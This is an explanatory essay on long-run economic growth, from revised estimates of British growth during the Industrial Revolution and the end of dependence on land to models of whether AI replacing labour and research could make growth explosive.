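Historians once thought growth rose much more sharply during the Industrial Revolution than later estimates suggest. The figures usually quoted from Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 work show total output growing about 2 percent a year between 1780 and 1801 and about 3 percent a year over the next three decades. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates down, with Crafts putting growth at about 1.3 and 2 percent a year for the same periods.

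Much of the revision concerned cotton. Cotton output grew very fast, but from a tiny base, and the older indexes of industrial production gave it too much weight. Suppose cotton output grows 10 percent a year and the output of all other industry grows 1 percent. If cotton makes up a twentieth of industry, total industrial output grows by about 1.5 percent. If a statistician mistakenly treats cotton as a fifth of industry, the estimate is 2.8 percent.

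Slower growth during industrialisation implies that the economy was larger at the start. For the same output in 1831, Crafts's growth rates imply an economy in 1780 about 55 percent larger than Deane and Cole's do. As Bouscasse and colleagues point out, the extra output had to come from earlier growth, and trying to date that growth led to much of the later research. Broadberry's team used Crafts and Harley's index of industrial production for the years after 1700, so its results do not independently support the revision.

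Workers had also begun moving from farming into crafts and workshops long before the factories. Broadberry puts farming's share of the workforce at 58 percent in 1522, 39 percent in 1700 (far below Maddison's estimate of 56 percent) and 37 percent in 1759. Crafts and workshops produced more by adding workers rather than machines. Output per industrial worker grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1522 and 1700. The rate then rose to 0.32 percent between 1700 and 1759, 0.57 percent between 1759 and 1801, and 1.23 percent over the next half-century.

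Industry sped up a great deal, but it was only about a third of the economy, and the rest improved more slowly. Faster population growth also accounted for much of the faster growth in total output after 1760. Growth in total output rose by 0.72 percentage points between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, and almost two thirds of that increase came from population.

Crafts and Mills tested statistically whether growth in Broadberry's series changed at particular dates. When they fitted straight trends, total output grew 0.60 percent a year from 1477 to 1781 and 2.04 percent a year from 1782 to 1913. A curve fits the later period better, and it shows growth climbing for decades to a peak of about 2.3 percent a year in 1857, then slowing. Someone born in Britain in 1760 would have lived through faster growth without seeing a year in which it clearly began. For output per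 head, Crafts and Mills found two increases in growth, one in the 1660s and another in the 1820s, though they chose those dates by eye.

### Fewer and smaller falls in output

Annual growth rates can also hide large swings. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, separated the years in which output per head rose from those in which it fell. Average growth is the share of rising years times the average rise, minus the share of falling years times the average fall. For Britain, the calculation looks like this:

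| | 1700–1750 | 1800–1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with a rise | 50% | 61% |
| Average rise in those years | 4.76% | 3.00% |
| Share of years with a fall | 50% | 39% |
| Average fall in those years | 4.31% | 2.73% |
| Added by rising years, points a year | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Lost in falling years, points a year | 2.15 | 1.05 |
| Average growth a year | 0.23% | 0.79% |

Average growth was higher in the nineteenth century than in the early eighteenth, even though years of growth added less to it, because years of decline subtracted 1.1 percentage points less. Broadberry and Wallis find the same pattern in other countries. In 18 countries that are now rich, output per head fell in about a third of years before 1950 and in about an eighth of years since. The reasons they suggest include the move out of farming, new technology, changes in population and less frequent war, and they see better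 institutions as the underlying cause.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that preventing bad years caused the increase in growth. An economy might grow 5 percent in good years and shrink 4 percent in bad ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of half a percent a year. If steadier harvests narrow the swings to a 3 percent rise and a 2 percent fall, average growth is still half a percent. If a new technology then adds half a percentage point to growth every year, the average doubles to 1 percent, with rises of 3.5 percent and falls of 1.5 percent.

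Although the technology caused the whole improvement, Broadberry and Wallis's method would attribute all of it to less shrinking, because good years now add less than they did at first. Something similar may have happened in Britain as farming, with its good and bad harvests, became a smaller part of the economy. Errors in the early annual figures would also exaggerate the swings in those years.

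Crafts and Mills give another reason for caution. In their tests, output per head usually returned to its previous trend after a shock. If so, a bad year did little lasting damage, because faster growth soon made up for it. Without the bad year, that faster growth would not have happened either.

Even if Britain grew faster because its economy shrank less, rich countries have little left to gain from shrinking less. In the early eighteenth century, replacing every year of decline with zero growth would have added 2.15 percentage points to Britain's average growth. Rich economies now shrink in an eighth of years, so a typical fall of 2 percent would lower their average growth by only a quarter of a point. Replacing those years with ordinary growth of 2 or 3 percent would add about half a point, assuming recoveries stayed as strong. The poorest countries have more to gain, since their output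 per head has fallen in 38 percent of years since 1950. Greater stability there could raise world growth, but it would mostly help those countries catch up with the richest and would not raise the level they are catching up to.

### Choosing a starting rate

A reasonable estimate of growth in Britain's total output before industrialisation is 0.6 percent a year, which is Crafts and Mills's trend for 1477 to 1781. Their margin of 0.04 percentage points either way reflects how closely the data follow the trend and leaves out errors in the data themselves. In Broadberry's table, growth rates for the half-centuries between the 1450s and the 1750s range from 0.40 percent, in the first, to 0.81 percent. He gives 0.49 percent for the first half of the eighteenth century, but another of his calculations, ending in 1759, gives 0.69 percent.

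Maddison's rate of about 1 percent a year is higher because it covers 1700 to 1820, and Broadberry's rates average almost exactly the same over those years.

Population growth accounted for about two thirds of the 0.6 percent, so most people saw only slow improvement. Crafts and Mills find that output per head grew by 0.27 percent a year between 1707 and 1822 and by 1.03 percent a year afterwards.

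Britain was growing faster than the rest of the world, but how much faster depends on which period of world growth is used for comparison. In Maddison's figures, world output grew 0.32 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, so Britain's rate was about twice as high. The same British rate was four times the world rate for 1000 to 1500, and about six times the average from the year 1 to 1820. Comparisons with earlier periods are weaker because the world estimates are more conjectural.

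The industrial precedent is much smaller in Britain than in the world figures. British growth rose from 0.6 percent to about 2 percent a year, a gain of 1.4 percentage points that left it at 3.4 times its starting rate. World growth rose by 2.7 points, to nine and a half times its starting rate. The advanced economies are now growing at about 2.1 percent. If their growth rate also multiplied by 3.4, it would reach about 7 percent a year, and output would double every ten years. If it instead rose by 1.4 points, it would reach 3.5 percent, and output would double every twenty years.

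## The escape from land, and whether labour is a similar limit today

Britain's growth rose partly because methods improved faster and partly because production came to depend less on land. Depending less on land can raise an economy's growth rate even if the pace of invention stays the same.

In the earlier Malthusian example, productivity grew 2 percent a decade and population grew 4 percent. Output per head stayed flat because the extra workers had to share the same land and so added only 2 percent to output. If a new technology makes land unnecessary, the extra workers add their full 4 percent. Total output then grows 6 percent a decade and output per head grows 2 percent, even though productivity grows no faster than before.

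### When factories become cheaper than farms

Firms will stop using land only if another method costs less. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, model an economy that can make the same good in two ways. Family farms need capital, labour and land, while factories need only capital and labour. With the values they chose, the two technologies are:

Farms: Y = A K^0.1 L^0.6 Z^0.3

Factories: Y = B K^0.4 L^0.6

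K is capital, L is labour, Z is land, and A and B are the productivity of farms and factories, respectively. Workers receive 60 percent of output in both sectors, and landowners receive 30 percent of farm output. Hansen and Prescott call the farm technology Malthus and the factory technology Solow, after Robert Solow, whose standard model of modern growth leaves out land.

A factory makes a profit when

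B > (r/0.4)^0.4 (W/0.6)^0.6

where W is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side measures how expensive the factory's inputs are, so factories have to be productive enough to cover it.

Leaving capital aside, suppose a farm worker earns 10 sacks of grain a year, and the same person in a factory could make goods worth only 6 sacks. Nobody opens a factory, because nobody would work there for 6. If factory methods improve by 1.2 percent a year, a factory worker's output reaches 10 sacks after about 43 years, and factories start to open.

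Farm methods may be improving in those years too, but in a Malthusian economy population growth absorbs the gains and the farm wage stays at 10. Factories will therefore eventually be able to pay that wage as long as they keep improving. If population were constant, better farming would raise the wage, and factories would have to match the higher wage. In the published version, *Malthus to Solow* (2002), technological progress likewise eventually makes the land-free technology profitable. Government policy can still delay the change by holding back factory productivity, which Hansen and Prescott suggest as a reason England industrialised before China.

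### The simulated transition

Hansen and Prescott simulated the change in steps of 35 years, or about one generation. They set farm productivity growth at roughly 0.09 percent a year, to match population growth of 0.3 percent a year before 1800. They set factory productivity growth at 1.2 percent a year, to match growth in output per head in rich countries since the Second World War.

Output per head is flat until the first factories open. Three generations later, less than 1 percent of workers and capital remain on farms. By then, land's share of income has fallen from 30 percent to under 0.3 percent, and growth in output per head is rising towards 2 percent a year.

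Workers leave farms this quickly because farms have to match factory wages. If the interest rate stays the same, doubling the farm wage requires cutting the farm workforce to about an eighth of its size, so that each remaining worker has eight times as much land. If the total population doubles over the same period, farming's share of the workforce falls to a sixteenth of what it was.

Population growth speeds up at first, as Malthus would have expected. Hansen and Prescott assume that it peaks when living standards have doubled, at a rate that doubles the population every 35 years. It then slows, and stops when living standards are 18 times their original level. They base this pattern on data from several world regions and do not explain it. The population boom does not push incomes back down, because factory workers do not have to share a fixed amount of land.

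The real change went in the same direction as the model's but took longer. Farmland in the United States was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870, 37 percent in 1929 and 9 percent in 1990. In England, Bouscasse and colleagues put land's share at 29 percent in 1860, a century after it began to fall. One likely reason for the difference is that the model has only one good, so a factory can make anything a farm can. Real factories could not make grain, so people had to keep farming until a few workers could feed everyone or ships could bring food from abroad. The model also moves straight from flat incomes to factories, without the slow growth that England had from the seventeenth century onwards.

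In this model, the end of dependence on land starts incomes growing, but most of the speed of that growth comes from the assumed rate of improvement in factory methods. Neither farm nor factory methods start improving faster, but factory methods improve 13 times as fast as farm methods throughout, even during the centuries when nobody uses them. If the two had improved equally fast, output per head would eventually have grown by only 0.15 percent a year.

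The estimates for England give land a larger role. Population grew 1.34 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. If land had still been as important as it was before 1760, that growth would have reduced annual wage growth by about a third of a percentage point more than it did with land at its 1860 importance. Output per head was growing 0.74 percent a year, so the decline in land's importance had a large effect, but faster improvement in production methods mattered about as much.

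### The scarce input in each age

Korinek describes three economic ages, each with its own production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In these formulas, T is land, A is the level of technology, and F is a rule for combining the inputs.

| Age | Production function | Inputs that can multiply | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A F(T, L) | People | Land |
| Industrial | Y = A F(K, L) | Capital | Labour |
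| Artificial general intelligence | Y = A F(K, L + M) | Capital and machines that do people's work | None in the basic version |

In the Malthusian age, an additional worker produced only enough to live on. In the industrial age, firms could build more machines but not make more workers, so labour became the scarce input. In advanced countries, wages rose about 20-fold along with output.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do. Korinek also assumes robots that can do any physical work. The formula adds M, the amount of work these machines do, to human labour, so a machine can replace a worker one for one. Because Korinek takes AGI as given, the formula describes the effects such machines would have and is not evidence that they are coming.

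Labour limits growth less than land did, because inventions that make each worker more productive still raise incomes by about 2 percent a year in rich countries. An economy that stopped depending on labour would start from growth of about 2 percent instead of zero.

Labour limits how much investment can raise output. If capital's share of output is one third, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 percent. Each further doubling adds another 26 percent, so investment alone cannot keep growth going for long. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would come close to doubling output.

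### Growth without a labour limit

Even then, growth would not have to be explosive. In the simplest case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), machines can do everything and output is proportional to capital. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital and output then grow 3.3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now. For 30 percent growth, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year.

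Growth would no longer stay steady as technology improved. If the 33 cents rose by 2 percent a year, output growth would keep climbing and reach 30 percent after about 70 years. With cheap machines that could quickly build copies of themselves, growth would reach that rate much sooner. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would accelerate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but how soon depends on what such machines cost and how much they produce.

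Land could also become a limit again. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can replace workers but production still needs some land or other natural resources. In the long run, the growth rate of output then equals productivity growth divided by those resources' share of income. This is the Malthusian formula n = g/a, with machines multiplying instead of people.

They put the present share of natural resources below 5 percent. With a share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would eventually produce output growth of 20 percent. With today's dependence on labour and a constant workforce, the same productivity growth produces about 1.5 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the resource share, and long-run growth would be 10 percent if the share were one tenth and 5 percent if it were one fifth.

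The formula also assumes that the share stays constant as output grows. If nothing could substitute for some scarce resource, its share would rise and its scarcity would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

They also work out when firms would start to replace workers with robots, and the condition resembles the one for factories. Suppose a robot that can do one person's job costs 1 million dollars and capital's share of output is one third. Firms start buying robots when they have more than 500,000 dollars of capital per worker, because another worker then adds more to output than another million dollars of ordinary equipment. If capital per worker were 250,000 dollars and grew 2 percent a year, it would reach that threshold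 in 35 years. If the price of robots halved, the threshold would fall to 250,000 dollars, and the economy would reach it at once.

Wages stood still in the Malthusian economy while factories improved. Because wages rise in the modern economy, a robot could eventually become worth buying even if its price never fell. A rich starting point therefore brings the switch closer, provided someone can build such a robot.

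### The parallel between land and labour

The case for treating labour as the modern counterpart of land rests partly on a similarity between the periods before steam and before AI. Between 1600 and 1800, English towns and workshops grew while the economy still depended heavily on land. Between 1970 and 2022, software and other information industries grew while the economy still depended on labour. On this view, AI could reduce the economy's dependence on labour, as coal and steam reduced its dependence on land.

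In both cases, the earlier period also created demand for the new technology. Britain in 1800 used a great deal of energy and had many skilled craftsmen. Modern firms pay high wages, which gives them a reason to save labour, and they have vast amounts of data for training AI.

A large rise in productivity would not be enough on its own to free the economy from dependence on labour. The spread of farming thousands of years ago raised output enormously but left people as dependent on land as before. For AI to end the dependence on labour, the AI sector (all services that AI systems and robots perform directly) would have to grow into most of the economy, and its whole supply chain would have to need little labour.

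The table shows why both conditions matter. It assumes that workers receive 60 percent of income in the rest of the economy.

| AI sector's share of output | Labour's share in the AI supply chain | Labour's share in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 57% |
| 90% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.5% |

An AI company's payroll is a poor measure of how much of its revenue goes to labour across its supply chain. Suppose a company earns 100 dollars, pays 20 to its staff and spends the other 80 on chips, buildings and electricity. If half of that 80 pays chip designers, builders and power-station staff, labour's share of the whole chain is 60 percent, no lower than in the rest of the economy. Economists do not seem to have seriously measured this share or checked whether it is falling, although they could do so without predicting what future AI will be able to do.

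Labour is least like land in the variety of work it covers. Coal replaced land mainly as a source of heat and motion, and one fuel could serve most of those uses. Labour includes nursing, plumbing, teaching, negotiating and thousands of other kinds of work, and any necessary job that machines could not do might limit total output. People may also spend more on such work as they grow richer, as they have on health care, and that would keep the AI sector from becoming most of the economy.

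However, England's incomes were rising well before 1860, while land still mattered a great deal, so growth did not require a complete escape from land. A partial escape from labour could also raise growth, but by much less than a complete one. If capital's share of output rose from one third to one half because machines took over some of the work, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would produce long-run output growth of 2 percent a year instead of 1.5.

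### Labour's share of American income

If machines were replacing labour on a large scale, workers' share of income would normally fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), the year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

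A narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was also at a record low in the same quarter, at 52.7 percent in a series that began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The two figures differ because gross domestic income also covers government, farms and housing.

Most of the decline in labour's share of US national income happened long before current AI. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). It was 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The first half of the 2020s therefore showed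 little of the fall that the parallel with land would suggest. The share then dropped one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, though quarterly figures are volatile.

Labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than machines replacing people. Suppose a firm sells its output for 100 dollars and pays 60 of that in wages. If a competitor leaves the market and the firm raises its prices by 10 percent without losing customers, labour's share falls to about 55 percent, although the same people are doing the same work. American corporate profits did rise, by 9 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Crosby. *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt 2026) lists technology, the decline of unions and the rise of China among researchers' explanations for the falling share.

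New technology can also lower labour's share while leaving labour just as necessary. If each machine needs an operator and a new design lets one person run two machines, operators become plentiful relative to machines. Firms can then hire them for a smaller part of the machines' revenue, even though every machine still needs an operator. Trammell and Korinek note that capital and labour still mostly complement each other in this way.

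Growth rates offer a further check. Between early 2000 and late 2026, the share going to capital and profits rose from about 36 to 47 percent. If automation caused all of that rise, the formula for a partial escape implies that output per worker should now grow about a fifth faster than before at the same rate of invention. Output per hour in American businesses grew only 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown 2.3 percent a year since then, compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. There is no clear sign of an increase due to automation in these figures, although slower invention could have hidden it.

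More recent figures are somewhat more suggestive. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose only 0.7 percent, much as English rents lagged behind output when land lost importance. But one year is too short to distinguish a lasting change from a good year for profits. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the productivity gains so far predate AI.

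A stable labour share would not rule out substitution either. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines build more machines without human labour, while consumer goods and services still need people. If the stock of machines grew 30 percent a year and capital's share in making consumer goods were one third, consumption would grow 10 percent a year. Workers would still receive two thirds of the income from consumer goods. They regard this as an edge case because it requires an exact balance between machines and people in making consumer goods.

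One sign that land had become less of a limit was that English wages eventually rose despite rapid population growth. A comparable sign for labour would be businesses adding capital much faster than workers, year after year, without the return on that capital falling.

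## How population growth fed new ideas, and when that link broke

The models of farms, factories and robots described so far mostly take the pace of invention as given. If new methods come from people, a Malthusian economy may speed itself up. Better methods feed more people, and some of those people think of further improvements, which feed still more people. The population growth that kept incomes low would then also have sped up invention.

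### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop from two assumptions. One is the Malthusian link between population growth n, productivity growth g and land's share of output a:

n = g / a

The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea also costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. Twice as many people therefore improve everyone's methods twice as fast:

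g = qL

L is the population and q is the average person's contribution to productivity growth. Combining the two equations gives

n = (q/a) L

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Total output grows at the same rate, because output per head stays constant.

Suppose land's share is one half and 100 million people raise productivity by 0.05 percent a year. Population then grows 0.1 percent a year. When it reaches 200 million, productivity is growing 0.1 percent a year and population 0.2 percent. This growth is hyperbolic, with the first doubling taking 500 years, the second 250 and the third 125.

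The model describes regions that share ideas, so it does not imply that populous countries are richer than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was richer than more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it was better able to use technology from elsewhere.

### When ideas get harder to find

Early inventors may have found the easiest improvements first. To allow for this, Kremer also uses a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, which one can write as

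g = q L^m A^(−b)

A is the level of productivity. The exponent m measures how much a larger population speeds up invention. If m is 1, doubling the population doubles the rate of progress. If people often duplicate each other's work, m is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 3, a 10 percent rise in productivity slows further progress by about a quarter, unless the population grows.

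In a Malthusian economy, productivity and population rise together. Output per head is proportional to A/L^a, and because it stays constant, A must be proportional to L^a. Substituting this into the equation shows that the growth rate is proportional to

L^(m − ab)

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is above zero, which means that m/b must be greater than land's share.

If m = 1 and b = 3, then m/b is one third. When land's share is one quarter, methods have to improve by 19 percent before the population can double. Ideas are then 1.7 times as hard to find, but twice as many people are looking for them, so growth is 19 percent faster. When land's share is one half, methods have to improve by 41 percent, which makes ideas 2.8 times as hard to find, so growth is 29 percent slower even with twice as many people looking.

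The table shows how many years each doubling of population takes if the first one takes 500.

| Doubling | Ideas equally easy to find (b = 0) | b = 3, land share one quarter | b = 3, land share one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Second | 250 | 420 | 707 |
| Third | 125 | 354 | 1,000 |
| Fourth | 63 | 297 | 1,414 |

Estimates of land's share fall on both sides of one third. Kremer considers a third high, since landlords usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies had some production outside farming. Hansen and Prescott used 0.3, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 0.54 for England before 1760.

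The ratio m/b is even less certain. Kremer estimated it at 2 by comparing productivity growth of 2 percent a year with population growth of 1 percent in modern economies. With that ratio, growth would accelerate whatever land's share was. But research effort has grown faster than population. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which means research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. If the same ratio held in the past, the Malthusian loop would have accelerated growth only where land's share was below about a third. Modern laboratories may be a poor guide, though, to how farmers and craftsmen found better methods.

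### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea level and cut several regions off from one another. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. Regions with more land should have started with more people, and if larger populations invent faster, those regions should then have pulled ahead. The table shows his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² |
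|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers, came third. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four larger regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

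Those odds do not rule out other advantages of large regions. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia. Ashraf and Galor found that such species influenced when farming began. With only five regions, it is hard to separate the effect of more people from that of better crops.

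The model also does better at ranking the regions than at predicting their densities. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, its estimate for Australia was close, but its estimate for the Americas was only 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure. The fit also required him to assume that population size affects growth about six times as strongly as his world population data suggest. He attributes the gaps partly to poor data and to differences in the quality of land.

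### Fitting the trend to world history

Kremer also tested the model on estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman looked at total output instead, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model lets growth rise with the size of the economy but adds random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry forward. He ran it 10,000 times starting from 10,000 BC. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

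When the model is run forward from 2019, output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Roodman does not expect that to happen. Real inventions take time to spread, and growth could exhaust natural resources. When he added exhaustible resources to the model, output exploded and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable.

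The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman chose the model's settings to match the same history. The data for most of that history are also largely population estimates in another form. His figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by Maddison's subsistence income of 400 dollars.

A harder test is to fit the model to the data up to one date and then predict the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths Roodman simulated from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those predictions included the earlier surge. All four figures since 1990 have been unexpectedly low. Industrialisation was therefore more abrupt, and modern growth has been slower, than smooth acceleration would produce.

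### The dispute over the early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argues that the early data cannot support a hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Errors in later figures matter too. In Kremer's data, world population grew 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. This apparent doubling of the growth rate depends on an estimate of 170 million people in the year 1. If the true figure was 255 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 percent, and the acceleration almost disappears. An error of that size is quite possible, since the other estimates Kremer lists for around that time range from 133 to 300 million.

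Garfinkel also analysed population data that stop in 1700, before industrialisation. He assumed that the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power, and estimated that power at between about −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero means steady exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model implies a power of 1. The data are consistent with steady growth or a mild acceleration, but not with the simple model. The example with a land share of one quarter, which gives a power of 0.25, falls within the estimated range. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are so poor.

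He thinks the evidence fits a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well. He also doubts that invention was the main source of earlier growth. Farmers cleared new land, and crops and animals spread to new regions. Potatoes and maize from the Americas may explain much of the Old World's population growth after 1500.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to show acceleration. But the figures also show slower growth than a hyperbolic trend would suggest, so discarding them removes evidence against the trend as well as for it. He thinks continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, because a theory of separate growth modes has to specify a growth rate for each period and a date for each change. He also pointed out that the growth rate kept rising after 1500,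 when the data are better, instead of staying flat and then jumping.

Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern. He finds a change from one kind of growth to another plausible because farming and industrial societies differ so much in their energy sources, transport, education and institutions. Roodman pointed out that hyperbolic growth requires only a power above zero. He estimates the power at about 0.55 for world output, so the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time output doubles. He is open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes.

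In England, where records are better, the rises in productivity growth after 1600 and 1810 look more like steps than a smooth curve. But England could borrow ideas from abroad, so its growth is a poor measure of how fast the world was inventing. The loop could also have existed without visibly accelerating growth. If m/b was close to land's share, more people would have had more ideas, but ideas would also have become harder to find, so growth would have been nearly constant.

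### How rising incomes cut the link

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. Kremer estimated that annual population growth rose by half a percentage point for each billion people, which would imply growth of about 4 percent a year at today's population of roughly 8 billion.

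The link broke because of the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in the developed countries. Kremer lists several explanations economists have proposed for why richer families have fewer children. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially if women's pay rises relative to men's. Families may also spend more on educating each child.

In a fuller version of Kremer's model, the loop accelerates until it brings both itself and the Malthusian economy to an end. Population can grow only so fast, and accelerating invention eventually outpaces it, so income per head starts to rise. Higher incomes lead to more births at first, but to fewer once they pass a certain level. Population growth then slows, and incomes rise faster still.

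After the transition, research no longer gained extra people automatically as the economy grew. Suppose the number of researchers stays constant while ideas get harder to find. Productivity growth then slows down. It can stay constant only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

g = (m/b) × growth rate of the number of researchers

With m = 1 and b = 3, productivity grows 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year. If the number of researchers doubles once and then goes back to growing 3 percent a year, productivity growth jumps to 2 percent, then gradually returns to 1 percent. Productivity ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling.

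Economists call these semi-endogenous growth models. They fit modern experience fairly well, because the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while growth in output per head has been roughly constant. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains modern growth in output per head. Countries can also add researchers by moving people out of other jobs, but not indefinitely, so he expects growth in output per head to slow as population growth slows, unless AI changes how research works.

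Growth may also have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson considered this and concluded that the demographic transition mattered more. The condition for acceleration supports his conclusion. Land's share had fallen well below a third in the richest countries by then, so even with m/b at 0.32, growth should have kept accelerating if higher output had still led to proportionally more people.

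### Workers built out of output

AI could restore the link if it could do people's work, including research. An economy cannot turn higher output directly into more adults, but it could use that output to build more computers and robots. The added AI workers would come up with more ideas, which would raise output and pay for still more AI workers. Davidson argues that because this kind of loop made growth accelerate before 1880, we should expect acceleration by default if AI brings the loop back.

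Roodman gives a simple example of why growth would accelerate. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling workers, machines and skills alone would double output, and better technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold. The economy can then invest four times as much in the next generation, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from two to six. Because inputs have tripled, output grows ninefold in the second generation, compared with fourfold in the first.

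Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for acceleration that applies to both kinds of economy. The ratio m/b must exceed the share of output due to inputs that do not grow with output. These inputs are land in a Malthusian economy and mainly labour in a modern one. The table assumes that m/b is one third and that research effort grows in proportion to output, which favours the modern economy.

| Economy | Inputs that do not grow with output | Their share of output | Does growth accelerate? |
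|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian, lower land share | Land | 25% | Yes |
| Malthusian, higher land share | Land | 50% | No |
| Modern | Labour and natural resources | About 65% | No |
| AI does all the work | Natural resources | About 5% | Yes |

An economy run by AI workers would resemble the Malthusian economy more than the modern one in that its workforce would grow with output. The loop would also be stronger. With m = 1 and b = 3, each doubling of output would eventually raise the growth rate by about 80 percent, compared with 19 percent in the Malthusian economy with the lower land share. Growth would keep accelerating unless ideas got harder to find nearly seven times as fast, with b above 20.

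The old loop was also limited by human population growth, which rarely exceeds about 3 percent a year. How fast an AI workforce could grow depends on what each worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about 15,000 dollars. At that cost, in a version of their model with no new ideas, an economy that saves a fifth of its output could grow 30 percent a year.

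This estimate assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If the full cost of an AI worker were 100,000 dollars and the economy saved a quarter of its output, the same model would give growth of about 10 percent, before allowing for equipment that wears out. That would be far faster than today's growth but well short of explosive.

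### Objections to the AI loop

Any necessary work that AI could not do, such as care if people insist on human carers, would limit total output. Davidson accepts that, for this reason, even very widespread automation might not lead to explosive growth. But he thinks firms might eventually automate the remaining tasks or reorganise their work to avoid them, and that partial automation could still raise growth for a time.

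More AI researchers might also be less useful than the model implies. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, and companies need permits, materials and power before they can build. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that such a bottleneck would keep growth below 30 percent, but says he has spent little time on the question. Regulation could slow growth too, though Erdil and Besiroglu think this would require lasting cooperation between countries, because any country that allowed faster growth would gain so much.

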